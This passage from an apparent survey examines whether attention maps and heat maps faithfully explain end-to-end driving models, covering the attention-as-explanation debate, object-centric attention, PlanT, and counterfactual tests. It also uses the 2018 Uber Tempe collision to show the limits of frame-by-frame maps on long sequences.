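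They tried to make the maps sparser by penalising widely spread attention. A moderate penalty raised the best CIDEr-D score for weak alignment from 64.2 to 69.5, but the controller's average acceleration error also rose, from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. With a penalty ten times as large, the error reached 5.02, so a map that is easier to read may come from a model that drives worse.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hint-AD*, similarly distinguish "declarative" text, which only justifies the car's behaviour, from "aligned" text, which uses intermediate outputs from the driving model's perception, prediction and planning. These outputs give the text generator more information than an attention map does. Using them still doesn't show whether the ones a sentence mentions affected the path, which researchers have since tested in driving VLAs by editing the models' inputs.

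### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about whether attention weights explain a model's output took place in language research. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, highly weighted words should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the output.

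Neither held reliably. For film reviews, the rank correlation of attention weights with gradients was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and with the effect of deleting each word it was about 0.30. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were exceptions, such as hospital summaries showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few telling words determined the answer and moving the attention away from them did change it.

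Jain and Wallace suspect that the encoder, which processes the words before attention weighs them, weakens the correlation between attention and gradients. Their encoder was a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so what it stores at the position of "waste" also contains information about the other words. With a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

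Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had taken a trained model and substituted new weights for one text at a time, so no model had learned to produce those weights. An average review has 179 words and the output is one number, so many combinations of weights would be expected to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original outputs while using very different attention. They succeeded on several datasets, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

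Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were useful to another model, a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the network achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, which was below the 0.863 it achieved when every word was weighted equally. So the original attention had picked out informative words. They conclude that attention can provide *an* explanation, but that anyone hoping for the one faithful account of a model's output should be cautious.

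Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method failed to produce alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that changing the training objective can make alternatives harder to find. By contrast, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes how to train models to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. It also questions the use of attention to explain models when saliency methods exist.

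Much of this carries over to Kim and Canny's model. Blacking out a cluster is like deleting a word, and their finding that most clusters were spurious is a rougher version of the mismatch that Jain and Wallace measured two years later. The model condenses 200 cells into one steering value, much as a review classifier condenses 179 words into one score, so different attention weights could probably produce a similar output here too. Each cell's features draw on a wide patch of the image, so a weight on one cell does not single out the pixels beneath it. Jain and Wallace place convolutional encoders somewhere between their recurrent encoder and the simple one.

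Before testing attention as an explanation, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether each task needed it by fixing all the weights at the same value. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that dataset, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Kim and Canny's comparison of their model with a recurrent model without attention is a similar check. The two models' steering errors were almost equal on the Comma.ai and Udacity footage. Kim and Canny present this as an advantage, but it is also a reason to doubt that attention affected the steering much. It isn't proof, because a network can come to depend on its attention weights even if another network does equally well without any. Shuffling the weights in the trained model and measuring its steering errors would have been a more direct test.

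### Training attention towards labelled objects

Many newer driving models are transformers, which use attention throughout instead of in a single step. Every cell of the image has a weight for every other cell, and each of several layers has several sets of these weights. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked with CIL++, a transformer that drives from three front-facing cameras. They found its attention maps "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly.

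They trained the model to produce readable maps. The CARLA driving simulator labels every object, so they could generate masks of the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres of the car. They averaged the attention weights in the last layer and added a training penalty for any difference between that average and the mask. The model needs the masks only during training.

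The driving improved as well. With 14 hours of training data, CIL++ completed 41% of its test routes in an unfamiliar town, and the guided version completed 79%, or 71% when the team added realistic errors to the masks. With 55 hours of more varied data, the two models completed nearly the same share of routes (70% against 73%), but the guided model broke fewer rules. Its infraction score, on which 1 means no infractions, was 0.70 compared with 0.51. All these results come from the simulator.

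When a pedestrian stepped into the road, both models correctly predicted that the car should brake, but only the guided model's map clearly showed the pedestrian. The pedestrian would be on that map even if the model had braked for something else, because the training rewards the map for highlighting every nearby pedestrian, car and lane marking, whether or not it matters at that moment. The penalty also applies only to the last layer, after three earlier layers have mixed information between cells. The guided model drove better, which suggests that the guidance changed what it learned, but Porres and colleagues did not remove the highlighted objects to see whether the braking changed.

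One of the alternatives they tried gives a firmer guarantee. It multiplies the camera image by a predicted mask, so the driving model receives nothing from outside the mask except the mask's outline. That version completed 66% of the routes and needed the mask while driving. Kim and Bansal (2020) had pursued a related idea at Waymo in *Attentional Bottleneck*, combining attention with an information bottleneck that limits the model to the important aspects of its input.

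*End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) describes a parking model whose attention learns from the gradients of the control outputs instead of from human labels. The paper reports that ordinary self-attention was scattered over irrelevant areas, while the new attention concentrates on the target parking space and its surroundings. This ties the map more closely to what affects the car's movement than a mask of everything a driver might look at. In *DriveBLIP2*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a map of important objects to guide written explanations. They report better scores than earlier models on the text's similarity to a reference, the same kind of measure that Kim and colleagues used.

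*Driving the Wrong Way* intervenes inside the network rather than on the image. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the driving model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To test a feature, the method sets it to its average value over the dataset and measures how the scores of the candidate paths change. An average value is closer to what the network normally processes than a black patch in a camera image is. Suppressing features associated with errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights without any retraining, which is evidence that those features influenced the driving.

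## Attention over detected objects

Kim and Canny's model gives a weight to each cell of a grid, and a single cell may contain parts of a pedestrian, the kerb and a parked car. Object-centric attention instead gives a weight to each detected object. The explanation becomes a short list, such as "pedestrian 0.84, car ahead 0.11, parked van 0.04", which an engineer can read without guessing what a red patch on a heat map covers.

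### From boxes to an action

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2018) combined a ready-made detector with a driving network in *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving*. The detector draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. The driving network computes feature maps for the whole image, and a pooling step condenses the part beneath each box into a fixed-length vector fᵢ. The network also averages its features over the whole image to get a vector G. A small layer called the selector uses fᵢ and G to score each object, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The model computes the weighted sum of the object vectors and passes it, along with G, to a final layer that chooses one of nine actions, which combine left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop.

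Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian, a car ahead and a parked van, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each feature vector has two numbers, the first favouring a stop and the second favouring driving on: (4, 0) for the pedestrian, (2, 1) for the car and (0, 3) for the van. The weighted sum is about (3.6, 0.2), and the ego vehicle stops. Without the pedestrian, the weights of the car and the van rise to 0.73 and 0.27, although neither has moved, and the sum becomes about (1.5, 1.5). Because the weights are relative, the van would have a weight of 1 if it were the only detected object, however irrelevant it was.

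Wang and colleagues also tried a sparse version, which keeps only the five objects with the highest weights. They trained the models on 1.6 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them at six urban intersections and two stretches of highway. In the city, the object-centric models drove further between interventions than a model with attention over pixels, but the pixel model did slightly better on the highway. In some scenes the pixel model ignored pedestrians and accelerated towards them, while the sparse model gave them high weights and slowed down.

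On real dashcam footage, the sparse model had a lower prediction error than a model without objects or attention when trained on 5% of the data (2.31 compared with 2.52), but a higher error when trained on all of it (2.10 compared with 1.80). A variant that placed the five vectors side by side instead of adding them reached 1.82, so merging the objects into one sum caused much of the increase in error.

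### Fixed boxes and the problem of position

*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) applies attention to fixed boxes rather than detected objects. Its model places the same 48 overlapping boxes, from small squares to half the image, on every camera image and predicts the steering from the weighted sum of their features. It has a separate attention layer for each of four commands, such as "turn left", so one scene can produce four different maps.

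The model completed 84% of its test drives in the CARLA simulator, compared with 69% for a version without attention. That version also lacked the boxes, so attention may not explain the whole difference. The boxes are unlabelled, so a highly weighted box at the lower right could contain a kerb or a cyclist.

Cultrera and colleagues did not use boxes that vary in number and shape because a box's features describe its contents but not its position in the image. Variable boxes would also require the model to score each box separately. When the researchers tried separate scoring with the fixed grid, success on routes with one turn fell from 97% to 47%, and with other traffic on the road, it fell from 91% to 39%.

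### BDD-OIA: reasons from a fixed list

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, added reasons for driving actions to the weighted objects. Their dataset, BDD-OIA (for "object induced actions"), contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers labelled the clips with four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". A clip can have several correct actions, because the labels cover what a car could do, not only what the driver chose.

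The model receives only the last frame of each clip. A pedestrian who has walked towards the road for five seconds may look the same in that frame as one who has stood at the kerb throughout. Later work kept this restriction. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) used the same 22,924 still images, and *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave only the last frame to GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images, to get more detailed descriptions.

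Xu and colleagues' model works much like Wang and colleagues', except that it keeps ten objects and predicts yes or no for each of the four actions and 21 reasons. The training loss is L = L(actions) + λ L(reasons), where λ sets how much the reasons count. Learning the reasons helped the model choose actions. Raising λ from 0 to 1 improved the F1 score for actions from 0.675 to 0.734, and for going left from 0.419 to 0.630.

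The reasons themselves were much less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.422. When every reason counts equally, the average is only 0.208, so the model did especially badly on rare ones. The most common reason has 7,805 labels and the rarest has 150. Xu and colleagues also varied what the model could use:

| Features available to the model | F1, actions | F1, reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects only | 0.605 | 0.351 |
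| Whole image only | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Whole image and ten random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Whole image and the ten selected objects | 0.734 | 0.422 |

The selected objects hardly improved the reasons, which were almost as good with ten random objects or with none. Most of the information apparently came from the whole image, although a display that puts a red box around a pedestrian beside the words "obstacle: person" suggests that the words came from the box. The action and the reason are also parallel outputs, like EMMA's path and boxes, so the action need not depend on the reason.

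The labels have errors too. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light visible. The image also has no reason for stopping or for avoiding a left turn. If the crowdworkers judged whole clips, a light that left the view before the last frame would produce this kind of traffic-light label. The dataset also has no boxes linking a reason to an object, so nobody can check whether the model selected the right pedestrian.

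### PlanT: ranking vehicles by relevance

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) is a transformer that plans a path in CARLA from a list of objects instead of an image. It describes each vehicle within 30 metres by six numbers: speed, two coordinates, heading, width and length. This solves the position problem that Cultrera and colleagues had. The list also includes the next segments of the route. A summary token, an extra entry in the list, collects information from all the others through attention, and a decoder turns it into four future positions for the ego vehicle.

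Renz and colleagues score a vehicle's relevance by adding up the summary token's attention weights on it across the whole network. They tested the scores with the rule-based driving program that PlanT had learned to imitate. When this program received information about only the vehicle that PlanT ranked highest, it kept 96.8% of its usual driving score, which combines route completion with infractions. With only the closest vehicle, it kept 29.1%. In one scene, PlanT correctly ranked a distant car above two nearer ones that were pulling away.

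The experiment shows that PlanT's attention usually identifies a vehicle the expert needs to avoid. It does not measure whether that vehicle influenced PlanT's own path. Renz and colleagues also ranked vehicles by removing them one at a time, which gave 82.8%, but they used a different planner for this, so the figures don't show that attention is better than removal.

PlanT did worse when measured against human judgement. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) asked 188 people with US driving licences to watch 13-second overhead videos from CARLA and mark the objects they would watch out for. On average precision, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, PlanT's attention scored 0.572, while ranking objects by distance alone scored 0.630.

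Distance therefore did much worse than PlanT in one test and better in the other. The expert mainly needs to see the vehicle it is about to hit, whereas people also mark vehicles that might suddenly change lanes. Gupta and colleagues attribute PlanT's weaker result to its short planning horizon, which they think draws its attention to the nearest few objects. They also removed each vehicle and measured how much another driving model's path changed. This method scored only 0.466, so the vehicles people consider important are often not the ones currently affecting the driving.

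### What a list of weights leaves out

An object missing from the input cannot get an attention weight. The original PlanT had no pedestrians in its input, so its weights could never have identified one as the reason for braking. *CaRL* (2025) had to add pedestrians and static obstacles before using PlanT for comparison. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) added pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, but not fences. The new model repeatedly hit fences while making room for oncoming cars. PlanT normally gets perfect object data from the simulator. When Renz and colleagues used a perception module instead, the driving score fell from 81 to 58.

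Attention weights can highlight the right object and still be misleading about how the model uses it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues edited PlanT 2.0's input to move roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still swerved around them. When they deleted the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it no longer reacted. A high weight on the cones would look sensible, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned a fixed response to cones and took little account of where they stood.

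Sometimes the cause is the ego vehicle's own angle rather than another object. In scenes where oncoming traffic should have made the ego vehicle wait behind an obstacle, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the vehicle on the spot. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. In the training data, the expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so the model had learned to treat its own angle as a sign that it could go.

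A weight for each object also doesn't show how the objects relate to each other. Suppose a cyclist is about to swerve around a parked van. The weighted list may include both, but not the fact that the van is in the cyclist's way. PlanT computes attention between every pair of objects and may use this relation, but its relevance score includes only the summary token's attention weights. Scene graphs store such relations, and researchers can also use them to identify the object that best explains an action.

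The list doesn't include the objects' history either. Wang and colleagues left the use of objects' continuity over time to future work. PlanT's input includes each vehicle's current speed, and removing it lowered the driving score from 81 to 72. But current speed alone doesn't show whether a car is braking or pulling away.

### Testing the weights by removing objects

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, directly tested whether PlanT 2.0's attention is faithful. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they used counterfactual removal, which means deleting one object at a time and measuring how the output changes. For each object they computed

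R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift of the planned path / 1.5 m)

and called the object relevant if R was greater than 1. If deleting a slow car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 metres per second, R is at least 2. The divisors allow for noise, because merely listing the same objects in a different order changes PlanT 2.0's output. In about one case in a hundred, reordering changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second.

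They then ranked the objects by attention and flagged every object above the first sharp drop. The table gives the results for Renz and colleagues' way of adding up the weights. The first two columns use a lenient threshold for the drop, which finds the largest number of relevant objects, and the last column uses a strict one, which gives the fewest false alarms.

| Road | Share found, one relevant object | Share found, two relevant objects | Share of flags that were correct, one flagged object |
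|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects mattered, attention typically identified about one of them. Even with the strict threshold, around half of the flagged objects at intersections and three-quarters of those on straight roads had no substantial effect. Using only the last layer's weights gave the worst results of the three methods tested. Porres and colleagues used this method when they trained attention towards labelled objects.

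Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 attends to the object directly ahead because the expert it imitates sets its speed based on that object. On a simple road, that is usually the right object to attend to. In one intersection scene, however, attention concentrated on a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another crossing the ego vehicle's path.

Some of these errors may come from the removal test, which can miss redundant causes just as Kim and Canny's masking can. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car that wants to turn left but has to wait for two approaching vehicles. Deleting either one leaves the turn blocked, so the test marks both as irrelevant. If attention correctly flagged them, the test would count that as an error. They propose adding each object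 on its own to an empty scene instead, which would show that either vehicle is enough to make the car wait. That method can miss objects that matter only in combination, such as two parked vans that leave too narrow a gap between them, although the car could pass either one alone.

Attention can also be spread too thinly to interpret. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agents Matter*, point out that a softmax over K similar objects gives each a weight of about 1/K. An average nuScenes frame has 27 pedestrians and vehicles, so each would get less than 0.04. Their end-to-end model, GameAD, estimates the collision risk between each candidate path and each road user from their distance and time to collision, assuming the most dangerous of the road user's predicted movements. The model keeps only the few riskiest road users and adds β times the risk to their attention scores before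 the softmax. If β were 2 and the scores were otherwise equal, a road user with risk 1 would get about 7.4 times the weight of one with risk 0.

GameAD's weights should be easier to interpret, but they partly reflect a risk formula that its designers chose. Similarly, the attention maps in Porres and colleagues' guided model reflect the masks used to train it.

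## The 2018 Tempe collision: why frame-by-frame maps fall short on long sequences

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators later published a timeline of what the software had computed, so we can ask how much of it they could have learned from heat maps.

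### The last 5.6 seconds

The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second. The woman was walking across the road from its left, away from any pedestrian crossing.

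Uber's system was modular. It detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras, and labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) with a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, usually had the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.

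| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
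| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Discarding the history was only one of the system's faults. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to use a few positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to do so.

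The delay left the car too little distance to stop. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the collision, the car was only about 22 metres away.

Even then the system did not brake for her, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed a one-second delay called action suppression. During the delay, the software held back braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds before impact. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision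 would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing in the middle of a block. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a newer version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. The newer version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included several other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much difference keeping the history made on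 its own.

### Heat maps at three moments

Suppose the investigators had made heat maps of Uber's perception software at 4.2, 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact.

A map over the camera image 4.2 seconds before the impact would have been almost useless to a human reader, because the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before it. Any heat would have covered a dark stretch of road. A map over the lidar points might have shown which of them produced the label "vehicle", which would help an engineer fix the classifier. It would not have shown that the radar had detected the woman 1.4 seconds earlier.

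At 2.6 seconds before impact, the label changed to "bicycle". A lidar map might have highlighted the wheels and frame, which would have looked right because she was pushing a bicycle. More importantly, the system lost her tracking history at that moment and then predicted that she would stay where she was. A saliency map scores only the inputs to a computation, so it would not have shown that her earlier positions were missing. A tenth of a second later, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The label was the same and the sensor data can hardly have changed, so the heat maps for "bicycle" at these two moments would have looked nearly identical despite the different predictions.

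At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was visible to the camera and a map would probably have highlighted her. From that map, an investigator could correctly have concluded that the system detected her before the collision, which rules out a failed sensor. But the map alone would also suggest that the system detected her too late, when it had first detected her 4.4 seconds earlier. None of the maps would have shown the one-second delay, because it was a rule in the planning software.

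The car began to slow about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the woman was partly in its lane. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Someone who read the speed record alongside a heat map that highlighted the woman in red could also have wrongly concluded that the car was slowing because of her.

A description of relations would have conveyed the movement better, by showing one object pass from the turning lanes on the left, through the next lane and into the car's lane as the car approached. But a program that built this description from Uber's own tracks might have split the woman into several objects, since the system treated the lidar detection at 5.2 seconds, for one, as a new object. Even a perfect description of the scene would not have revealed that the software discarded her tracking history. The investigators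 needed the system's data and an account of its design to establish that.

### The four-second claim

Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023) write in *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* that image-based explanations "can hardly be used to interpret long-term sequences (more than 4 sec)". The Tempe timeline is a little longer than that. The claim appears in their discussion of related work, without an experiment to support it or a reference for the figure. Elsewhere in the paper, they use four seconds only as the length beyond which they call a scene long-term. Their experiments measure how quickly a computer can build their graph and how much storage it takes. They do not compare the graph with heat maps, and they acknowledge that they have not fully demonstrated its usefulness.

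The same sentence cites Kim and colleagues' work on written explanations, which is an awkward example. Its 40-second videos average nearly four labelled actions each, so if the actions fill the videos, the average action lasts more than ten seconds.

To test the claim, researchers could plant a fault in a driving model, then give some people heat maps and others relational descriptions of clips lasting 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. If heat maps helped people find the fault only in short clips, while descriptions helped at every length, that would be good evidence for the claim, but it wouldn't show why heat maps failed on long clips. The model may receive only a short stretch of video, a heat map may be unable to represent what happened, or the viewer may be unable to take it all in. Of these three limits, only the model's input window has a definite length in seconds, and it differs from model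 to model.

### The model's input window

PilotNet takes in a single frame, and Kim and Canny trained their steering model on one-second clips of 20 frames. The driving VLA in *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) receives the current frame and three earlier ones from each of three cameras, at half-second intervals, a window of 1.5 seconds.

If a model has no memory, its window limits what a faithful explanation of one decision can mention. Suppose the output at time t depends only on the last k frames:

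yₜ = F(xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ)

Changing an older frame without changing these k frames cannot change yₜ, so nothing in the older frame can help explain the model's output. If PilotNet steers around a pedestrian who has spent eight seconds walking towards the road, the pedestrian's earlier movement does not explain the steering.

Events from before a model's input window can still affect its decisions indirectly. A car that slowed down five seconds ago is now in a different place than if it had kept its speed, so its camera produces a different image. AutoVLA also receives the car's speed, acceleration and past actions, which may reflect those earlier events. A faithful explanation of the current decision could mention the car's low speed, but the model may have no information about what caused it.

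Memory extends the reach of an explanation. Kim and Canny's recurrent network updates its summary h at every frame:

hₜ = G(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A frame from ten seconds ago can therefore affect the steering now, if enough of its influence survives. If each step preserves 90% of that influence, then at 20 frames per second, 12% remains after one second and only 0.02% after four. If each step preserves 99%, 45% remains after four seconds. Kim and Canny's network can run for longer than a second, but in training it started each one-second clip with a new summary computed from the first frame, so it was never rewarded for retaining anything from before the clip.

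Twenty seconds of driving contain many decisions, each with its own reasons, and an account of the whole drive connects them by describing what happened in between. The Tempe timeline is such an account. At 2.6 seconds, the system made its prediction with a new label and no history. That explains the prediction, but only the longer account shows which movements the system had discarded. Somebody could write a similar account for a car driven by PilotNet, as long as readers did not mistake it for a list of what the network used for its last decision.

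The case is also weaker evidence for long windows than it first appears. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about two metres in 1.5 seconds, so a window as short as AutoVLA's could show that the woman was crossing. Uber's system had several seconds of detections but kept failing to connect them.

### Identity, relations and change in a heat map

At 20 frames per second, the 200 attention weights per frame in Kim and Canny's model add up over a 20-second drive to

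200 × 20 × 20 = 80,000 weights

spread over 400 maps. Even if every weight were faithful, an important part of the story would be missing. Nothing in the numbers states that a hot cell in frame 100 and another in frame 140 cover the same pedestrian. The hot area may have moved because the pedestrian walked, because the car turned, or because the model began to rely on something else.

Frame-by-frame maps also don't show relations between objects, such as whether a pedestrian is approaching the lane. A viewer has to work that out from the camera images by comparing positions in several frames and allowing for the car's own motion.

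Some methods supply part of what frame-by-frame maps lack. Kim and Canny's clustering in space and time can join hot areas from neighbouring frames, which gives a region some continuity. At 20 frames per second, a pedestrian moves about seven centimetres between frames, so the regions usually overlap. At AutoVLA's two frames per second, the distance is about 70 centimetres, not counting the car's own motion. Weights on tracked objects provide more continuity because each weight belongs to a known object. With 27 pedestrians and vehicles in each of 40 labelled frames, an average nuScenes scene would need roughly 1,080 weights, far fewer than 80,000. These weights still don't show how the objects moved relative to one another.

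### What a viewer can take in

People can follow 20 seconds of ordinary driving video fairly well, but they answer some questions about it much better than others. Cannons, Ranjbar Alvar and colleagues (2025), in *From Segments to Scenes*, wrote 5,861 questions about 150 nuScenes videos and tested people on a tenth of them. The participants scored 87.5% on putting events in order and 64% on how long an action lasted. They scored 50% on identifying the frames in which an action took place, compared with 42% for random guessing.

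Some of these percentages come from only about ten questions. Cannons and colleagues also suspect that the low score for finding frames is partly due to categories that are hard to tell apart, such as "stopped" and "stopping", and to labels that covered whole segments instead of single frames. Still, the results suggest that a viewer can learn the order of events from a 20-second video but only roughly when each one happened.

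The participants watched video without heat maps. A heat map adds a second moving pattern, which an investigator has to match to the video. In the Tempe case, the predicted path changed between 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before the impact. At 20 frames per second, that is two frames, which most people would miss at normal speed.

### Attribution across frames

Researchers have been extending saliency maps from images to video since at least 2017. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) passes importance backwards through a recurrent network to produce a map over both space and time in a single pass. Earlier methods had to delete frames or parts of frames repeatedly, which was slow. The paper uses its maps in action recognition and video captioning to find the stretch of video that corresponds to an activity or phrase. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) instead alters parts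 of a video across space and time to find those that affect the output. Neither method has a built-in limit of four seconds.

*Play Fair* (2020) gives each frame a score based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A frame's score is the average change in the output from adding that frame, across all possible orders of adding the frames. Suppose a model recognises that a pedestrian is crossing only if it has both an early frame and a late one. Its output is 0 with either frame alone and 1 with both. Whichever frame is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each frame is second in one of the two possible orders, so each scores 0.5.

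These scores are correct, and they show that the early frame mattered, which a heat map of the last frame would miss. But they don't show that the difference between the two frames mattered, because two independent clues that each added 0.5 to the output would get the same scores. The computation needed for exact scores also grows quickly with the number of frames. Twenty frames have more than a million subsets, so longer clips require approximations.

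### Driving models with memory

A driving VLA needs a lot of computation to process a long input window. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) calculates how much for a model with four cameras, ten images per second and 200 tokens (units of input) per image. A history of 0.4 seconds takes 3,200 tokens. Four seconds takes 32,000, and the computation for attention rises a hundredfold because the model computes a weight for every pair of tokens. The paper proposes a memory in words that carries information about important objects and events forward during a drive.

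Several other recent models store a reduced version of the past. *VLDrive* (2025) keeps features from a set number of preceding frames and averages them to help the model focus on moving objects. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) combines a short-term memory of the current scene with a long-term store of traffic rules and lessons from earlier drives.

Old information can also do harm. *MomADv2* (2026) filters its stored plans because some no longer fit the current navigation command. *Not All History Helps* (2026) notes that the previous plan may be unreliable when the car is braking, stopping or restarting. Its model, StableDrive, computes a reliability weight for that plan before combining it with the current one. Both models learn when to use past information, whereas Uber's software discarded it by a fixed rule.

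When a model has memory, a faithful explanation can refer to events from before the current window, but it is harder to check. A stored vector may contain traces of many objects, and a heat map of the current image does not cover it. Memory stored as words is easier to read, and an entry such as "pedestrian walking towards the road on the left" would be close to the explanation a passenger wants. But the entry may have no effect on the car's path, and researchers would have to delete or change it and rerun the model to find out.

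### Driving models on longer videos

Cannons and colleagues designed their questions to test models, which have to answer from about 40 frames of a 20-second video or about ten frames of a five-second segment. They chose five seconds because most single actions by a vehicle, such as a turn or a lane change, finish within that time. This may be the best available reason to draw a line near four seconds, since a longer clip is more likely to contain several actions that an explanation has to connect.

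Random guessing scored 34.4% on average and people scored 74.7%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash both scored about 52%, and the best open model, InternVL3-38B, scored 56.5%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

Putting the car's recorded positions into words helped most. Cannons and colleagues wrote a program that uses these positions to assign each five-second segment one of eight descriptions. If the car's heading changes by more than 10 degrees, for instance, the program outputs "turn left" or "turn right". Adding the descriptions to the video raised InternVL3-38B's score from 56.5% to 65.7%, while adding the raw positions they were based on raised it only to 57.0%. The smaller InternVL3-8B did better with the descriptions alone than with the video alone on five of the seven types of question.

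This supports the idea behind qualitative graphs that categories such as "stopping" are more usable than measurements. However, the program describes only the ego vehicle, and its eight categories are the same ones the questions use, so it comes close to supplying some of the answers. InternVL3-8B gained 13 percentage points on questions about the ego vehicle but fewer than 5 on questions about others. Descriptions written by the models themselves were less reliable. When each model first described the segments in words and a language model answered from those descriptions, the average score rose from 44.5% to 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell from 55.2% to 48.8% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

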